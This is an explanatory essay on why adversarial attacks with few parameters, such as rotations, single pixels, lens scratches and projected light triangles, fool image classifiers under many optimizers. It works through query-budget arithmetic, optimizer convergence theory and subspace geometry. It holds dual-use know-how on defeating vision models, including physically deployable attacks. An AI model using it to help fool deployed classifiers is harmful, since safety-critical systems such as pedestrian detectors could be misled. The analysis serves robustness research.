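# Why adversarial attacks with few parameters succeed under many different optimizers

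## What is an attack with few parameters, and what is claimed about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants engineers have tuned on large collections of labelled pictures. The network computes a probability for each possible label and returns the label with the highest one. Such classifiers are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but small changes to a photograph can make them err. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for such a change.

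The search produces an adversarial example. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original but that looks much like the original to a person. Nobody can state exactly what looking alike means, so most researchers use a distance instead. They write both pictures as lists of numbers, subtract one from the other, and measure the difference with a norm, a rule that turns a list into a single length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many numbers changed. Perturbation size means a distance of this kind, and it is undefined until one names the norm.

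How an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole network, including its constants, and can calculate how a slight change anywhere in the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit pictures and read the model's answers. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, assume that these answers include the probabilities, though some attacks need only the most probable label. A query is one evaluation of the model on one changed picture, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make.

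### A rule and a search

An attack consists of a rule and a search. The rule g takes the original picture x and a list of k settings, θ = (θ₁, …, θₖ), and returns a changed picture g(x, θ). Each setting has a permitted range, and the permitted lists form the parameter space, Θ. The search method, called the optimizer, looks for a θ in Θ that makes the classifier err on g(x, θ). Most optimizers do this indirectly. They increase a loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls, and stop when the predicted label changes.

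The familiar pixel attack fits this scheme. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, let every one of those numbers move independently between −ε and ε. Their rule adds θ to x and clips any value that leaves the valid range, and the quantity they maximize is

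−log p(x + θ) − α‖θ‖²,

where p is the probability of the correct label and α sets the penalty for a large change (measured in the ℓ2 norm). A change in which every pixel may move on its own like this is an unstructured perturbation.

A few-parameter attack uses a rule with only a handful of settings, roughly 2 to 20. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by an angle φ and shift it by a pixels sideways and b pixels up or down, so that the pixel at (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

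(u cos φ − v sin φ + a, u sin φ + v cos φ + b).

That makes three numbers, whatever the resolution of the picture. They allow at most 30 degrees of rotation and shifts of about a tenth of the image size. Other attacks need a few more numbers:

- 4 for the angle and offset of two scratches on a lens cover, with which He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, mislead models that estimate distance;
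- 5 for the position and colour of one pixel, in the attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*;
- 9 for the centre, radius, colour and three corner angles of a triangle of light, in the attack of Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*.

All of these are structured perturbations: a fixed rule produces the change, and the attacker controls only its settings.

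An attack with few parameters can still change an image a lot. A slight rotation alters almost every pixel, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that the change can be large in an ℓp norm (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) while looking harmless to a person. The one-pixel attack is tiny in the ℓ0 sense, but it doesn't limit how much that pixel's value can change. Su and colleagues describe attacks that can change every pixel as searching a small ball around the original image, whereas few-pixel attacks search low-dimensional slices of the space of all images and can move far from the original along them.

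The setup in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) is a borderline case. It uses 13 to 69 settings, depending on the task, to generate an entire scene, including furniture, lighting and human poses. There is no original picture to stay close to, and most of the tasks have more than 20 settings, but the search problem has the same form.

A few quantities describe how such a search can go. For a picture x with correct label y, the failing region is the part of the parameter space in which the classifier errs:

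F(x) = {θ in Θ : C(g(x, θ)) ≠ y},

where C gives the classifier's label. The failing fraction is the share of the parameter space, by volume, that F(x) fills. (Where a setting takes only whole values, such as a pixel's row, one counts values instead of measuring volume.) The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turns into errors. A perfect search would succeed on every picture whose failing region is not empty, and the share of such pictures is the attainable success rate. No optimizer can exceed it, and a poor one may fall well short.

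Engstrom and colleagues tried a fixed grid of rotations and shifts on each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%, so the attack succeeded on about 90 of every 93 pictures that the classifier had got right, or 97%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 76% to 31%, a success rate of about 59%. Rotations and shifts between the grid points may cause further errors, so the attainable success rates are at least this high.

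The effective dimension of an attack is the number of settings, or combinations of settings, that appreciably change the model's output. It can be smaller than k, which counts every setting whether or not it matters. For example, if the colour of a light triangle hardly affected the classifier, the nine-number attack would behave much like a six-number one.

### How the optimizers choose the next trial

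Grid search lays evenly spaced points over the parameter space and tries them all. Engstrom and colleagues use 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 queries per picture. The results of earlier queries don't affect which points are tried later.

"Random search" can refer to two methods. In the simpler one, the attacker draws settings independently and keeps the most damaging draw. Engstrom and colleagues call this "worst-of-k", where k is the number of draws. In the older, stepwise method, which *Square Attack* (2019) applies to pixels, the attacker randomly changes the current best candidate and keeps the change only if it improves the objective. Only the stepwise method uses the results of earlier queries to guide later ones, so a comparison that includes "random" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which method was used.

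Gradient ascent calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. L-BFGS, which was used to find the first published adversarial examples, also uses changes in the gradient over its last few steps to estimate how the loss curves, and adjusts its next step to match. Both methods normally need white-box access. A black-box attacker can approximate the gradient by changing one setting slightly at a time, which takes at least one extra query per setting at every step.

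A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate settings. It selects the more damaging candidates as parents, combines settings from two parents to make each child (crossover), and then changes a few of the child's values at random (mutation). The children form the next generation.

Differential evolution also keeps a population of candidates. It makes each new candidate by taking one member, a, and adding a scaled difference between two others, giving a + F(b − c). The new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better. As the members become more alike, the differences shrink, so the steps get smaller without a preset schedule. Su and colleagues use F = 0.5 and a population of 400 for up to 100 rounds, or up to about 40,000 queries to search over five numbers.

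In particle swarm optimization each candidate, or particle, has a velocity. Mosli and colleagues give the standard update, in which the new velocity is

w·v + c₁r₁(s − θ) + c₂r₂(b − θ).

Here v is the old velocity, b is the best position this particle has found, and s is the best position any particle has found. The weights are w, c₁ and c₂, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers. The particle then moves by its new velocity, so it keeps some of its momentum while drifting towards both its own best position and the swarm's.

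CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples each generation of candidates from a normal distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it along the directions in which they lay. If a rotation does damage only when combined with a leftward shift, the distribution can tilt to follow that combination.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of the queries made so far. The model predicts the loss for any untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimizer then queries a setting where the predicted loss is high or the uncertainty is large. TuRBO, the variant that Nugent and Deng use, proposes new points only within a region around the best one found and restarts when that region becomes too small. Fitting the model and choosing points take computing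 time, so the method is useful mainly when each query takes a lot of time or money.

### Three steps in one claim

The claim about these attacks runs roughly as follows: with so few numbers to set, almost any search method will fool the classifier, and this shows that classifiers are fragile to structured changes. Engstrom and colleagues come close to stating all of it for rotations and shifts. They call their parameter space "low-dimensional enough" for exhaustive search, report that a few random queries usually suffice, and conclude that classifiers are highly brittle. The reasoning has three steps:

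1. Search. A space with few parameters is easy to search, so almost any optimizer will find an error if the space contains one.
2. Existence. The space does contain errors, for a large share of pictures, even though it holds only a sliver of all possible changes.
3. Inference. The success of the attack therefore reveals a weakness to structured changes.

People tend to make these claims together, but any of them can be false while the others are true. If a classifier handles every permitted rotation correctly, its three-parameter space is still easy to search, but no optimizer will find an error. Even with only three parameters, errors could also exist but fill just a millionth of the space, and a search of a few hundred queries would probably miss them.

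The inference can fail even when search and existence both hold. A patch of light that covers the whole object would fool a person too, so an error on such a picture is not evidence of fragility. An error by itself also doesn't show that the structure of the change caused it, because the same classifier might do just as badly under an unstructured change of similar size.

### A weak and a strong version

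The search step has a weak and a strong version, which are often confused. The weak version is that many different optimizers find errors. The strong version is that the choice of optimizer hardly matters, so several optimizers given the same attack, pictures and query budget will have nearly equal success rates.

The weak version is easy to support, because researchers have reported success with different optimizers. Su and colleagues used differential evolution on single pixels, and Zhao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on light triangles. *RFLA* (2023) used particle swarm optimization for an attack with reflected light, which needs eight or more numbers depending on the shape. But these attacks had different rules and targets, so their results cannot show whether swapping the optimizers would have changed anything. Testing that requires running several optimizers on the same attack.

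*Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) compares optimizers for attacking programs that detect pedestrians in infrared images. Random optimization succeeded in 58.56% of cases, particle swarm in 62.54%, differential evolution in 74.72% and a genetic algorithm in 80.00%. Every method succeeded more than half the time, which is consistent with the weak version of the claim. The gap of more than 21 percentage points between the best and worst methods is evidence against the strong version. Random optimization also needed an average of 253 queries, compared with 118 for the genetic algorithm.

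The strong version also needs a stated query budget to be informative. Nugent and Deng prove, under mild assumptions, that any optimizer whose queries eventually cover the parameter space will approach the worst case, though the number of queries this takes may be arbitrarily large. Even independent random sampling therefore matches the best method if queries are unlimited, while nearly every method is guessing blindly if it has only one. Differences between optimizers can only appear at budgets between these extremes, so a report of "no difference" may mean only that the budget was too large or too small.

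Some of the researchers behind these attacks do not believe the strong version of the claim. Zhao and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they consider their nine-parameter problem non-convex, meaning that the loss can have many separate valleys, and expect traditional methods to get stuck in a poor one. Engstrom and colleagues found grid search much more powerful than gradient ascent when only three parameters had to be set. For attacks that use the model's probabilities, Zarzecki and Arabas wrote in 2026 that the effect of the optimizer "remains under-explored".

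## Why should few parameters make the search easy for almost any optimizer?

Independent random sampling is the simplest optimizer, because earlier results don't affect later draws. If it already succeeds within the query budget, a better method can improve on it only a little. The argument that few parameters make the search easy therefore starts with how many random draws an attacker needs.

### Blind guessing

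Take one picture with failing fraction p. A uniformly random setting misses the failing region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one finds an error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each random draw lands in the failing region with probability p, then to have a 95% chance of at least one success in n draws, the attacker needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 59 draws if p is 5% and 299 if p is 1%. For small p, n is close to 3/p, so a failing region a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many queries to find.

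The number of parameters, k, does not appear in the formula, so it can make blind guessing harder only by making p smaller. The failing region's shape, position and number of pieces don't appear either. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) used the same formula to study how to choose the settings for training a neural network. It considered a hidden box filling 1% of the search space, first in three dimensions and then in five. In both cases, the chance that T random draws would hit the box was 1 − 0.99ᵀ.

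### How the failing fraction depends on k

Rescale every setting to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the failing region is a box 0.3 wide along each axis. It then fills 0.3ᵏ of the parameter space:

| Parameters (k) | Failing fraction | Random draws for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 110 |
| 5 | 0.24% | about 1,200 |
| 9 | 0.002% | about 152,000 |
| 13 | 0.000016% | about 19 million |
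| 20 | 0.0000000035% | about 86 billion |

All five rows count as "few parameters", but the difficulty of blind guessing varies widely among them. Guessing is easy for an attack with three parameters, like rotation and shift, takes many guesses for one with nine, like the triangle of light, and is infeasible at 20.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the box stays 0.3 wide as k grows. To fill 1% of the space, a box must span 22% of each range at k = 3, 60% at k = 9 and 79% at k = 20. A failing region could well be that wide. If a classifier errs under almost any bright triangle of light, wherever its corners lie, nine parameters are no harder to search than three.

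Reducing k can also exclude the perturbations that cause errors. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) describes a perturbation made by repeating one small square tile across the picture, so that the attacker has to choose only the tile's values. According to the paper, a smaller tile makes the search easier and faster, but the rigid pattern may lower the success rate. A smaller parameter space may therefore have a lower attainable success rate, however quickly an optimizer can search it.

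### Parameters that hardly matter

Suppose only r of the k settings affect whether the classifier errs. The failing region then spans the full range of the others, so its volume is 0.3ʳ instead of 0.3ᵏ. With r = 3, a nine-parameter attack has a failing fraction of 2.7% and needs 110 random draws instead of 152,000. The attacker doesn't have to know which three settings matter. The effective dimension, r, therefore predicts the difficulty of a random search better than k does.

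Bergstra and Bengio measured effective dimension for a neural network with seven training settings, on eight sets of small images. They fitted a Gaussian process to the results to estimate how quickly performance changed with each setting. Between one and four of the seven settings mattered, depending on the data set. Two random trials were often enough for a reasonably good result on data sets where one or two settings mattered, while those with three or four needed at least eight trials. Eight random trials matched or beat grid searches that had used 100 trials on average.

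Random search did less well in their tests on a larger network with up to 32 settings. Compared with an expert's partly manual search, 128 random trials found a worse model on three of the eight data sets and a better one on one. Low effective dimension is therefore common enough to take seriously, but we can't assume that a particular attack has it, because these results concern training settings, and an attack's designer may have chosen each parameter precisely because it changes the image.

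### Grids and exhaustive search

A grid search over k parameters, with m values for each, takes mᵏ queries. With ten values per parameter, that is 1,000 queries for three parameters and a billion for nine. At a thousand queries per second, the first search takes one second per picture and the second takes more than eleven days. With 20 parameters, even two values per parameter requires 1,048,576 queries. Engstrom and colleagues could search their space exhaustively because it had three parameters, so their argument does not extend to every attack described as having few parameters.

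A coarse grid is enough to find the failing region if that region is a wide box. Any interval of width 0.3 between 0 and 1 contains at least one of the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a grid of those three values per axis is certain to hit the box in the table above. It takes 27 queries at k = 3 and 19,683 at k = 9, far fewer than random search needs for 95% certainty. But the attacker would have to know the width in advance, and real failing regions need not be boxes.

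Grids also waste queries on repeated values. A 10 × 10 × 10 grid uses 1,000 queries but tests only ten values of each setting. If one setting alone decides the outcome, and the classifier errs over 5% of that setting's range, all 1,000 queries may miss. A thousand random draws test a thousand different values of that setting and are almost certain to hit. In simulations with up to 512 trials, Bergstra and Bengio found that a few grids were the best way to find cube-shaped targets, but most grids were the worst. When the targets were long in some directions and thin in others, random draws beat every grid. Sobol sequences, which spread points evenly without lining them up, beat random draws by only a few percentage points.

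### Why an error should have neighbours

The calculations so far take the size of the failing region as given. There is also reason to expect that any error has other errors near it.

Let M(θ) be the highest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong label, minus the probability it gives to the correct one, when the attacker uses setting θ. The classifier errs when M(θ) is positive. Assume that M cannot change faster than some fixed rate L:

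|M(θ) − M(θ′)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. Suppose the classifier errs at θ* with a margin of M(θ*) = m > 0. At distance d from θ*, the margin is at least m − Ld, which is positive when d < m/L, so every permitted setting within m/L of θ* also causes an error.

If we measure distance by the largest change in any one parameter, the neighbourhood is a cube with side 2m/L. It fills (2m/L)ᵏ of the parameter space if it lies wholly inside, and at least (m/L)ᵏ if θ* is in a corner. With m = 0.3 and L = 2, the full cube has side 0.3, which gives the failing fractions in the table. Halving the margin divides the guaranteed volume by 2ᵏ, which is 8 at k = 3 but 512 at k = 9. A smaller margin therefore hinders an attacker less when there are few parameters.

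The guarantee is weak when the error is barely an error. With m = 0.001 and L = 2, the cube fills only a billionth of a three-parameter space. L can also be large, since it combines the network's sensitivity to its input with the picture's sensitivity to the settings. Whole-number settings cause another problem. In the one-pixel attack, moving the pixel by one column changes two places in the picture abruptly, and the classifier's output may jump. The true failing region can, of course, be much larger than the guaranteed cube. (A defender who knows L can use the same inequality in reverse, to rule out errors between tested points.)

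### What guided search adds

An optimizer that uses earlier results can follow the loss uphill from a correct prediction towards an error, rather than having to land in the failing region by luck. Theorists usually state the problem as minimization, so the error corresponds to a minimum. How k affects the length of the search depends on what they assume about the loss landscape.

**Gradient estimates.** A black-box attacker can pick a random direction u, query the model at θ and at θ + μu for some small μ, and use

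((f(θ + μu) − f(θ)) / μ) · u

as an estimate of the gradient, where f is the loss. A random direction captures on average only 1/k of the gradient's squared length, so it is natural for the cost to grow with k. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved that such methods usually need at most k times as many iterations as methods that use the full gradient. The journal version with Spokoiny, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), gives the same factor.

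This result assumes that the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and it depends on how smooth the loss is. For a smooth convex loss, Nesterov's bound on the number of iterations needed to come within ε of the minimum grows as k/ε. For a convex loss with kinks, the bound for the two-query method grows as k²/ε². If the loss is smooth but not convex, about k/ε² iterations are enough to find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε. That point may be a poor local minimum, where the classifier still labels the input correctly.

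In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) assumed a convex loss, a bounded search region, gradients of limited size, and the same random noise in both queries of a pair. After T iterations, the error is at most about √k times as large as with true gradients. This agrees with Nesterov's factor of k, because the error shrinks as 1/√T, so a method needs k times as many iterations to make up a factor of √k. They proved that no method restricted to such function values can improve on this by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

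In theory, descending into a single valley takes about 50,000 times as much work with 150,528 free pixel values as with three parameters, if the two landscapes are equally well behaved. This is a large advantage for few-parameter attacks, but it does not help the attacker choose the right valley, and Engstrom and colleagues did better with a grid search even though they had exact gradients.

The simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-evolution strategy, is a random search that draws its steps from a normal distribution and adjusts their size as it goes. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) describes earlier proofs that its convergence rate on simple quadratic functions is proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of parameters. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) extends the analysis to functions that are smooth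 and bowl-shaped around the global optimum, where the rate is of order a/(kb), with a and b the lower and upper limits on the curvature. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to k and to b/a, which measures how stretched the bowl can be.

CMA-ES tries to search a stretched valley with fewer queries by learning the valley's shape. Its covariance matrix holds k(k + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 6 for k = 3 and 210 for k = 20, but more than 11 billion for the pixel attack. Having few parameters makes this learning practical. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) reports a proof that CMA-ES converges on ellipsoidal functions, with its distance from the minimum shrinking by a roughly constant factor per iteration. However, such functions have only one valley, and the result doesn't establish how the number of queries grows with k.

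Gissler's own theorem allows any number of local minima, but it applies to a simpler strategy that does not adapt a covariance matrix. If that strategy starts close enough to a well-behaved local minimum, with small enough steps, it converges with high probability to that minimum, which need not be the global one. As with gradient estimates, the guarantee covers the descent but not how the attacker finds a suitable starting point.

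The theory of Bayesian optimization covers the search of the whole space, and the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with k. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) analyzes noise-free queries and losses of a known degree of smoothness ν. In the worst case, the best possible error after n queries falls at a rate of about n^(−ν/k), so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of queries by 10^(k/ν). With ν = 1, that factor is 1,000 for k = 3 and a billion for k = 9, the same as the number of points in a grid with ten values per axis. With ν = 2.5, it is about 16 for k = 3 and 4,000 for k = 9.

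Bull also showed that an optimizer can reach the best worst-case rate with query points fixed in advance, if it then fits a good enough approximation to the results. Choosing queries adaptively therefore does not improve the rate on the hardest loss of a given smoothness. But Bull considers fixed points a poor method on average, and an attacker cares more about ordinary losses than about the hardest one.

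The guarantees look better for extremely smooth losses. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) bounds the regret, the total shortfall from the best possible value over T queries. With the squared exponential kernel, a standard model of very smooth functions, the regret grows at most roughly as √T · (log T)^((k+1)/2). The power of T no longer depends on k, but the logarithmic factor can still be large. Ignoring constants, the bound at T = 1,000 and k = 9 allows an average shortfall of about 500 per query, which is useless for a loss that varies by about 1. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) reduces the growth to √(T ln² T) for functions drawn from a known Gaussian process. This removes k from the logarithm's exponent, though the constant factor may still depend on k.

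Optimizers have done better in practice than these bounds suggest. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports a widespread belief that, without special assumptions, Bayesian optimization works only up to about 20 dimensions at common budgets. Every few-parameter attack would fall within that limit. The limit now looks doubtful, because *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) shows that the standard method can work far beyond it if the model assumes smoother functions as the dimension rises.

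Papenmeier and colleagues traced many of the earlier failures to poor starting values, which prevented the software from fitting its model to the data. At around 1,000 dimensions, they attribute good performance to searching near the best points found so far, not to an accurate model of the whole space. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tries linear models, which take smoothness to its extreme. So search doesn't suddenly become hard beyond 20 parameters, and a smooth loss with 100 parameters may be easier to search than a jagged one with ten.

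### Why the budget decides whether optimizers differ

An attack success rate averages over pictures with very different failing fractions. Imagine a test set in which 60% of the pictures have a failing fraction of 20%, another 20% have a failing fraction of 1%, and the rest contain no error at all. The attainable success rate is 80%. Compare independent random draws with a guided optimizer that is no better on the easy pictures, but has a 5% chance per query of finding an error on the hard ones. (A real optimizer's chance would change as it learned, but a constant one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

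| Queries per picture | Random draws | Guided optimizer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 55.5% | 61.6% | 6.1 |
| 30 | 65.1% | 75.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 72.7% | 79.9% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |

The guided optimizer is five times as efficient on the hard pictures at every budget, but the two methods' success rates in the table differ clearly only at the middle budgets. By 1,000 queries both methods have found nearly every error, so the success rate reflects the classifier and the parameter space rather than the optimizer. When there are few parameters and the failing regions are wide, an ordinary budget of several hundred queries can easily be enough for both methods to reach this point.

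This requires the optimizers to keep exploring. A method that settles in a poor local optimum and never restarts will stay below the attainable rate at any budget. Global methods can also fail. Bull proved that a common form of Bayesian optimization, which re-estimates its model's parameters as results come in, may never find the minimum of some smooth functions.

Different optimizers can also have nearly equal success rates with thousands of parameters. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier through all 3,072 of its input values, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. Their attacks were targeted, so the classifier had to return one particular wrong label. All five optimizer set-ups succeeded on at least 99.5% of the attacks, but they differed in how many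 queries they needed. Consensus-based optimization, which pulls a population of candidates towards a weighted average of their positions, needed the fewest per success, 494 on average, and a closely related method needed the most, 1,833.

Consensus-based optimization had a median of 310 queries, compared with 1,786 for natural evolution strategies, a method that estimates gradients from random samples. With a budget of 700 queries, the first would have succeeded on more than half of the pictures and the second on fewer than half. A table of success rates at 10,000 queries doesn't show this difference. The agreement between those rates can't be credited to a small parameter space, because the parameter space wasn't small.

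### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems for optimization apply to problems with a finite number of possible inputs and losses. Averaged equally over every way of assigning a loss to each input, any two optimizers that never repeat a query perform equally well after any number of queries. This is because the losses in a typical assignment are unrelated to each other, so the results so far carry no information about the untried inputs. If a fraction p of the inputs in such a patternless landscape are failing inputs, every such optimizer has roughly the same chance of success after n queries as random search, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as n is small compared with the number of inputs.

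This result doesn't show that the choice of optimizer is irrelevant to a particular attack, because there one query does carry information about its neighbours. For example, rotating a photograph by 10 degrees or by 10.1 degrees produces nearly the same picture and usually nearly the same loss. The theorems also hold for parameter spaces of any size, so they cannot explain why few parameters in particular should make optimizers equal. And they imply equal performance at every budget, whereas the optimizers in the attack on infrared pedestrian detectors had clearly different success rates.

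An optimizer can beat random search only by exploiting some regularity in the loss, and a method that suits one attack may not suit another. For example, Roith and colleagues found that consensus-based optimization needed the fewest queries on CIFAR-10, but in targeted attacks on ImageNet it performed worst of the methods they compared.

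## Why would so small a set of changes contain an error at all?

A smaller parameter space is easier to search, but it may also contain fewer errors. Forbidding some of the changes up to a given size can't make new errors possible, so it can't raise the attainable success rate. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as C_V^ε ⊆ C^ε. C^ε is the set of pictures that some change of size up to ε can move across the classifier's boundary, and C_V^ε is the set for which a change within a restricted set V can do so.

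An attack with few parameters is a restricted version of a pixel attack only if both have the same size limit. A rotation of 30 degrees changes many pixel values by much more than 8 levels out of 255, so it is not a restricted version of a pixel attack with that limit, and it can succeed on pictures where that attack fails. The important quantity is therefore how much larger a change must be to cause an error when the attacker can make it in only a few directions.

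### How close errors are when every pixel can move

Against a standard classifier, an attacker who controls every pixel needs only a tiny change for almost any picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They take all the inputs that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio,

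(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and it equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

By this ratio, the set had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and over 130,000 of 150,528 for a standard ImageNet network. Real photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions by the same measure. A set that extends so far in nearly every direction will pass close to almost any picture. In a toy model that uses an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions as the set, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid drops from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all of them. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional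 sets resisted pixel attacks better. That correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the dimension causes the fragility.

Even if every picture has an error close to it, a thin slice through the picture may not contain one. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) describes a method that cuts image space with random flat slices of a chosen dimension, then uses optimization to search each slice for inputs of a target class. The method builds on the fact from linear algebra that two flat subspaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. By that count, in an image space of 150,528 dimensions, a slice would need about 20,500 dimensions to be sure of meeting a 130,000-dimensional set. The count is rough, because real class regions aren't flat and an attacker usually needs only some wrong label, at any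 confidence, but nine dimensions is still far fewer than 20,500.

### The cost of a random subspace

In the simplest model, the classifier's boundary near the picture is flat. Let f(x) = w·x + b be positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The shortest path across the boundary runs along the gradient w and has length f(x)/‖w‖. If the attacker can only make changes in a k-dimensional subspace V, those changes affect f only through P_V w, the projection of w onto V, so the shortest path has length f(x)/‖P_V w‖.

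The second length divided by the first is 1/α, where

α = ‖P_V w‖ / ‖w‖

is the alignment between the subspace and the gradient. If the gradient lies wholly in V, α is 1 and the restriction costs nothing. If the gradient is perpendicular to V, α is 0, and no change within V will cause an error, however large it is.

A random subspace is easy to analyze. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so k of its d coordinates account for k/d of the total on average. The alignment of a random k-dimensional subspace is therefore about √(k/d), and the change it requires is about √(d/k) times the smallest one possible. For nine parameters and a picture of 150,528 numbers,

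√(150,528 / 9) ≈ 129,

so an attacker confined to nine random directions needs an ℓ2 change about 129 times larger than an attacker who controls every pixel. The factor is 274 for two parameters and 87 for twenty.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved how far a particular random subspace can deviate from this average. They call the setting "semi-random" because the subspace is chosen at random and the attacker then chooses the worst change within it. For a single flat boundary and k = 9, their constants give a range of 77 to 297 for the factor, with at least 90% probability.

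They also measured the factor on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each network and a new random subspace for each picture. The average was within about 10% of √(d/k) on every network, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the dimensions. But on ImageNet, a hundredth is still about 1,500 dimensions. For k = 10 they give only an example, in which a network labels a slightly noisy picture of a cauliflower as an artichoke.

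Real boundaries also curve. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is small. This condition becomes stricter as k falls, because the step to the boundary gets longer and the boundary can curve more over that distance. At k = 9, their constants require a radius of curvature at least 440,000 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. When they estimated curvature from two-dimensional cross-sections, the condition held at d/1,000 dimensions, or about 150 for an ImageNet picture. The figure of 129 is therefore an extrapolation, and the true factor will be lower wherever the boundary curves towards the picture.

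The smallest adversarial changes are so tiny that even a factor of 129 isn't prohibitive. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that a change in one random direction must have an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to fool an ImageNet classifier on most pictures, when each value runs from 0 to 255. The average picture has a norm of about 50,000. With nine random directions to combine, the required norm falls by a factor of √9, to about 6,700. This typically changes each value by 17 levels, which is visible but far from enough to ruin the picture.

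A structured attack can easily make a change of that size. For example, a patch of light that covers 5% of the picture and brightens every value beneath it by 100 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 8,700. One reason so small a set of changes contains errors may therefore be that the changes are large.

### Other ways of measuring size

How much an attack is weakened by having few dimensions depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker may change only k of an image's d pixel values, chosen at random, each by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit). The best attack on a linear classifier moves each of these values by ε in the more damaging direction, so the damage is ε times the sum of their absolute weights. That sum is about k/d of the sum over all d values. To make up for this, ε has to grow by a factor of d/k, which is about 16,700 for nine values. If an attack on all the pixels had to move each value by one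 level, an attack on nine random values would have to move each by about 16,700 levels, but a pixel value can change by at most 255.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, combine these cases into one rule. For a limit in the ℓp norm, success depends on the single quantity

ε (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor is √(k/d) for ℓ2, where q is 2, and k/d for ℓ∞, where q is 1. The rule was derived from a linear classifier and tested with gradient attacks on networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Plotting success against ε gave a different curve for each k, but the curves almost coincided once ε was multiplied by (k/d)^(1/q). The rule works less well for p = 1.

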